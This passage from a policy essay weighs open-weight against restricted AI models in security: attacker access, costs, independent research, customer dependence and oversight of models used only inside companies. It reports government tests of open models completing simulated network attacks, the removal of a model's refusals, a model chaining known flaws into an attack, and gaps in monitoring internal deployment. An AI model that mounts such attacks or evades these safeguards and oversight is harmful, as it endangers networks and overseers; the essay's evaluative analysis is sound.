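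Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that regulators and developers have the situation backwards, because attackers can run near-frontier open models privately and without monitoring while defenders can't get the best closed model. He expects criminals to sell each other access to these open models, as they already do with stolen passwords. His claim that nothing could now stop attackers from carrying out long tasks in secret was too strong for GLM-5.2, which averaged only 11 of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated network attack. The claim became more plausible in July with Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. In a joint test, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though the simulated network had no active defenders.

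Open models are also cheap enough for small teams. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists GLM-5.2 at $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, about an eighteenth and a twenty-eighth of what Glasswing members paid for Mythos Preview. But attackers pay the same prices, and in Anthropic's tests, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws into a working attack for $20.40, after 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of its own work.

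A cheap model doesn't help a defender who has no time to use it. A critic of open release told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. This is a good argument for delaying publication, but it also means that hospitals would benefit more from help installing patches than from wider access to restricted models.

### Researchers, customers and countries

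Independent safety researchers lose the ability to check what developers claim. AISI notes that some safety research, including some of its own, requires a model's weights. Anthropic could measure how easy it is to remove GLM-5.3's refusals because Z.ai had published the weights. Outsiders can't run the same experiment on Claude, so they don't know how well its refusals would hold up if someone stole its weights. When the British and American institutes compared Kimi K3 with closed American models, they tested the closed models with system-level safeguards switched off, which university researchers rarely have the access to do.

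The main burden on customers is uncertainty. A developer can change a model, retire it or close an account, and in June a government order made Claude Fable 5 unavailable to everyone. Four days later, Z.ai published GLM-5.2, which customers can download. No supplier can withdraw a downloaded model, so it gives customers a fallback. The main drawback is that this fallback is several months behind the best model.

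Countries without access face the same attackers as those with it. Glasswing left out most of the world, and the June order showed that the US government can cut off foreign users overnight. Governments and companies elsewhere can turn to Chinese open-weight models, which are already popular worldwide because they are cheap and easy to adapt. An American restriction may increase the use of Chinese models abroad without reducing the number of people who have the restricted capability.

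Restrictions also concentrate power. The same few companies build the models that can attack software, decide who gets them early, and sell the means of defence. jyn, in *a year to fix security*, credits Glasswing and Daybreak with a lot of good but is uneasy that both became commercial products after the initial funding. Governments gain influence too, because a handful of companies is easier to pressure than thousands of people with copies of the weights. Publishing the weights lets many more people use a model but does not give them the means to train one, so users of GLM-5.3 still depend on Z.ai for its successor.

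### Models that work only inside the company

A developer's own staff can still use a model that the public can't. Jeremy Howard made this complaint about Anthropic in June. Anthropic says that by August, Claude was leading about a quarter of its AI research and development.

Withholding a model from the public may even increase the company's lead over its competitors. Suppose a model makes research 1.5 times as fast, and the company uses it for four months before anyone else has anything similar. The company does six months' work and gains two months on its competitors. This would lengthen L and give defenders more time to prepare, but more of the newest capabilities would be closed to outside examination. Epoch AI can't place a model on its index without enough public test results, so its figures might not show the growing gap.

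Public release brings scrutiny from thousands of users, competitors and journalists. When a model is used only inside a company, the developer largely decides what to investigate and disclose. In OpenAI's internal test in July, for example, Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Most legal powers that can stop a model apply to its release or sale, so they have little effect on a model the company never offers to anybody.

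The objection to using a model internally before release is that outside oversight often begins only at release, when the model may already have been doing research for months. This does not justify releasing a dangerous model. A company has to run a model to find out whether it is safe, and a few hundred employees are easier to monitor than millions of customers.

Embedded evaluators are the remedy the companies themselves have endorsed. They come from an independent organisation but work inside a developer, where they can see its models and internal activity as the work happens. METR's review of the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, came afterwards. In September, Anthropic committed to the idea without waiting for others, and OpenAI promised to match it. Both pledges are voluntary, like the outside audits in the White House accord.

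To judge whether a model is speeding up research, embedded evaluators would need records of how staff use it and access to the model without its safeguards. They would also need the right to publish findings without the company's approval, and protection against losing their access when a finding is unwelcome. If they had all this, they could give each company the evidence it lacks that its competitors are showing restraint, provided it trusted the evaluators at those companies.

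UK AISI and CAISI first published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. They found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop attacks, but neither institute had the power to delay the release.
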